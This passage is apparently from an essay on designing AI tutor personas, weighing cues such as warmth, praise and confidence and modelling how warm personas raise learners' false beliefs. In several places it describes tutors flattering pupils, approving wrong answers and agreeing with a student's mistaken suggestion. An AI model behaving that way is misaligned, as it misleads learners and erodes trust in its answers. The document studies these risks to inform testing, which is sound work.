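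This is sensible advice for avoiding disappointment, but it doesn't calibrate the learner's trust. A tutor may be right about 98% of fractions questions and 80% of history dates, and no single persona setting can suit both. Even within fractions, the learner needs a cue that changes from answer to answer.

Fitting the persona to the learner is also difficult, because the beginners who seem to gain most from a polite tutor are the least able to catch its mistakes. A polite tutor could still be right for them, but only if the designer has checked that it is as accurate as the direct version.

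A designer could combine these positions by leaving out cues that do not help learning, choosing the remaining ones to suit the task, and rejecting any that make the answers less accurate or the mistakes harder to see.

### Cue by cue

The table applies this to eight common cues. The evidence ratings refer to learners' trust and learning, and the advice in the last column is partly judgement where the evidence is limited.

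| Cue | What it gains | What it risks | Strength of evidence | What a designer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | A small average gain in learning, and a way to direct attention | Attachment in young children; high expectations at first | Good on learning, mixed on trust | Include one only if it points things out, and make it plainly non-human |
| Voice | Leaves the eyes free for a diagram; helps weak readers | Can make answers seem more accurate | Moderate, mostly from comparing speech with silent text | Make it optional, and keep the text on screen for checking |
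| Name | Gives pupils a way to refer to the tutor | May suggest a person, or a skilled role such as "coach" | Very weak, because experiments rarely vary the name alone | Name the function, such as "Fractions practice" |
| "I" | Can make an expression of doubt more effective | Suggests a mind with opinions and feelings | Weak, mainly one experiment with adults | Avoid "I feel" and "I care"; test "I'm not sure" where rules allow it |
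| Warmth | Politeness helps some beginners | Raises trust ratings even for an incompetent chatbot; training for it can add errors | Good on models, moderate on learning, weak on reliance | Use polite wording, and compare accuracy with a plain version |
| Praise | May keep a discouraged pupil working | Can tell a pupil that a wrong answer is right | Good on false approval, weak on praise alone | Praise a specific correct step, after checking it |
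| Confidence | Makes a correct answer clear and quick to use | Strongly increases acceptance, whether or not the answer is right | Good, though mostly from adults and quizzes | Vary it with the tutor's measured accuracy |
| Memory of the learner | Lets the tutor choose a suitable next problem | Invites disclosure and a sense of friendship | Weak on trust | Store skills and mistakes, and leave out personal details |

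How confident the tutor sounds deserves the most attention, because it strongly affects reliance and, unlike a face or a name, can vary with accuracy. To match the two, the designer has to measure how often the tutor is right when it sounds sure. If answers that begin "This is definitely" are wrong one time in eight, the tutor should stop saying "definitely". Telling the model to hedge every answer won't make its confidence match its accuracy.

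Praise should be specific. "Brilliant!" applies to everything the pupil has just written, including the error in line three. "You found the common denominator. Now look at the sign in line three" praises a correct step and directs her to the error. The tutor must identify the correct step to give such praise, so a model that can't do that reliably shouldn't give praise.

A tutor can use memory to help a pupil without seeming like a friend, as the Cognitive Tutors did with their skill meter. Under the English standards, a product may remember what a pupil enters only if doing so supports her learning or staff need the record for monitoring. A tutor that remembers a pupil's old misconceptions might also repeat them, because models are more likely to give a wrong answer when a student suggests it. This hasn't been tested with long-term memory, but a designer could reduce the risk by storing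 each misconception with its correction.

The entry on names is mostly a guess. Experiments usually change the name along with a face, a role or a manner, so they rarely isolate the name's effect, and a tutor called "Fractions practice" may be no safer than one called "Maya". Using a descriptive name takes little effort, though, and a company that believes its character's name helps pupils could easily test one against the other.

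### When more errors meet less checking

If a warm persona both causes more errors and makes learners less likely to notice them, the two harms multiply. The number of false beliefs learners form per question is the tutor's error rate times the share of errors they miss.

Suppose a plain tutor gets 15% of its answers wrong and learners miss 70% of the errors. They will accept 10.5 false answers per 100 questions. Now suppose a warm version makes 7.4 more errors per 100 questions, the average rise Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training, and learners miss 85% of its errors. They will accept about 19 false answers per 100 questions.

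| Tutor | Answers that are wrong | Errors that learners miss | False beliefs per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15% | 70% | 10.5 |
| Warm, with more errors | 22.4% | 70% | 15.7 |
| Warm, with less checking | 15% | 85% | 12.8 |
| Warm, with both | 22.4% | 85% | 19.0 |
| Warm but equally accurate, with useful hedges | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |

The two effects add about 5.2 and 2.3 false beliefs separately, but 8.5 together. The combined effect exceeds their sum because the less careful learner also misses most of the extra errors. A company that tested only the model, or only the learners, would therefore underestimate the harm.

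The percentages for missed errors are assumptions. No experiment has shown that a warm manner raises the share from 70% to 85%, or that hedges would lower it to 50% for a tutor like this one. If warmth added errors but did not affect checking, the second row would apply. Learners could miss no more than 47% of the warm tutor's larger number of errors if the missed errors were to fall back to 10.5, which would be hard for beginners.

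The starting error rate matters too. Suppose a better tutor is wrong 2% of the time, and a warm version is wrong 3% of the time. With the same change in checking, false beliefs would still rise by about 80%, but only from 1.4 to about 2.6 per 100 questions. A school might accept that if the friendlier tutor kept many more pupils practising. Skye's maker could make the same argument, since approved lessons should contain few errors that a persona could lead pupils to miss.

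### Tutors and general assistants

Much of this applies to any AI assistant. Someone asking about a tax deadline also needs the assistant's expressed confidence to match its accuracy, and is worse off if a friendly persona makes the model agree with her mistake. Developers of general assistants should therefore compare accuracy across personas and measure what users do with wrong answers. They may have more reason to do this than developers of tutors, because a test will probably reveal a pupil's mistake about fractions, but a user may not discover a mistake about a tax deadline until she is penalized.

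The advice about withholding answers applies only when the aim is learning. An accountant who asks an assistant to reformat a spreadsheet wants the task done, and guiding questions would annoy her. Giving her the finished result may be good help, though a student who asks for a finished answer in class may be over-relying on the assistant.

Some users need both quick help and lasting skill, such as a new programmer who has a deadline today but must also be able to do the work next year. Anthropic's constitution suggests asking whether people would endorse their reliance if they thought about it, and recognises that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This test is reasonable for adults but works less well for children, who may sincerely think it is fine to skip their homework.

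Other rules in the English standards depend on the users' age. Time limits and alerts to a school's safeguarding staff make sense for a 10-year-old, whether she is learning fractions or just chatting, but they would be intrusive for an adult taking an evening course.

### What to measure before release

A supplier's account of how it designed a persona doesn't show that the persona is safe. The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that certification schemes for educational technology rely heavily on vendors' documents, and that independent checks of how systems behave are limited. The persona rules are especially easy to satisfy on paper, because an inspector can immediately see whether a tutor has a face, but not how many of its mistakes pupils believe.

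Developers should test the model first, because those tests are cheap. They can give the plain and warm versions the same questions from the subjects the tutor will teach, then add the wrong suggestions, discouragement and repeated pushback that come from real pupils. Each conversation needs to run for several turns. Detecting a rise in errors from 15% to 17% would take about 5,300 questions per version if each version answered a separate set, and fewer if both answered the same questions.

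Tests with learners are more expensive and matter more. Researchers should randomly assign learners to a plain or a warm tutor, with the same hints and a few planted errors in both, and record how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. If each learner met one error, about 120 learners per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 70% to 85%. Researchers should correct every planted error before the learners go home.

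About a week later, the learners should predict their scores and then take a test without the tutor. The test would show whether they had learned the material and whether they still believed any of the planted errors after the correction. The predictions would show whether the warm tutor had made them overconfident. A questionnaire about trust is worth including, but a high trust score should count in the tutor's favour only if the learners also rejected most of its errors.

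Emotional dependence needs separate measures, taken over weeks of ordinary use. Developers could record how often pupils share personal information, how long they keep using the tutor after finishing their work, and whether they ask their teacher fewer questions. Under the English standards, products are already expected to monitor the first two, but not how often pupils accept wrong answers. That measure would be a useful addition to the certification scheme.

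Developers should also decide in advance what result would stop a release. For example, a company might refuse to launch a persona that raised false beliefs by more than one per 100 questions, unless it also produced a clear gain on the delayed test. Without such a rule, developers will be tempted to keep a character that pupils like and explain away the errors.

Under the English standards, suppliers are expected to test new versions of a product, or of its underlying model, before release. This testing should cover updates meant only to improve tone or personality, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.
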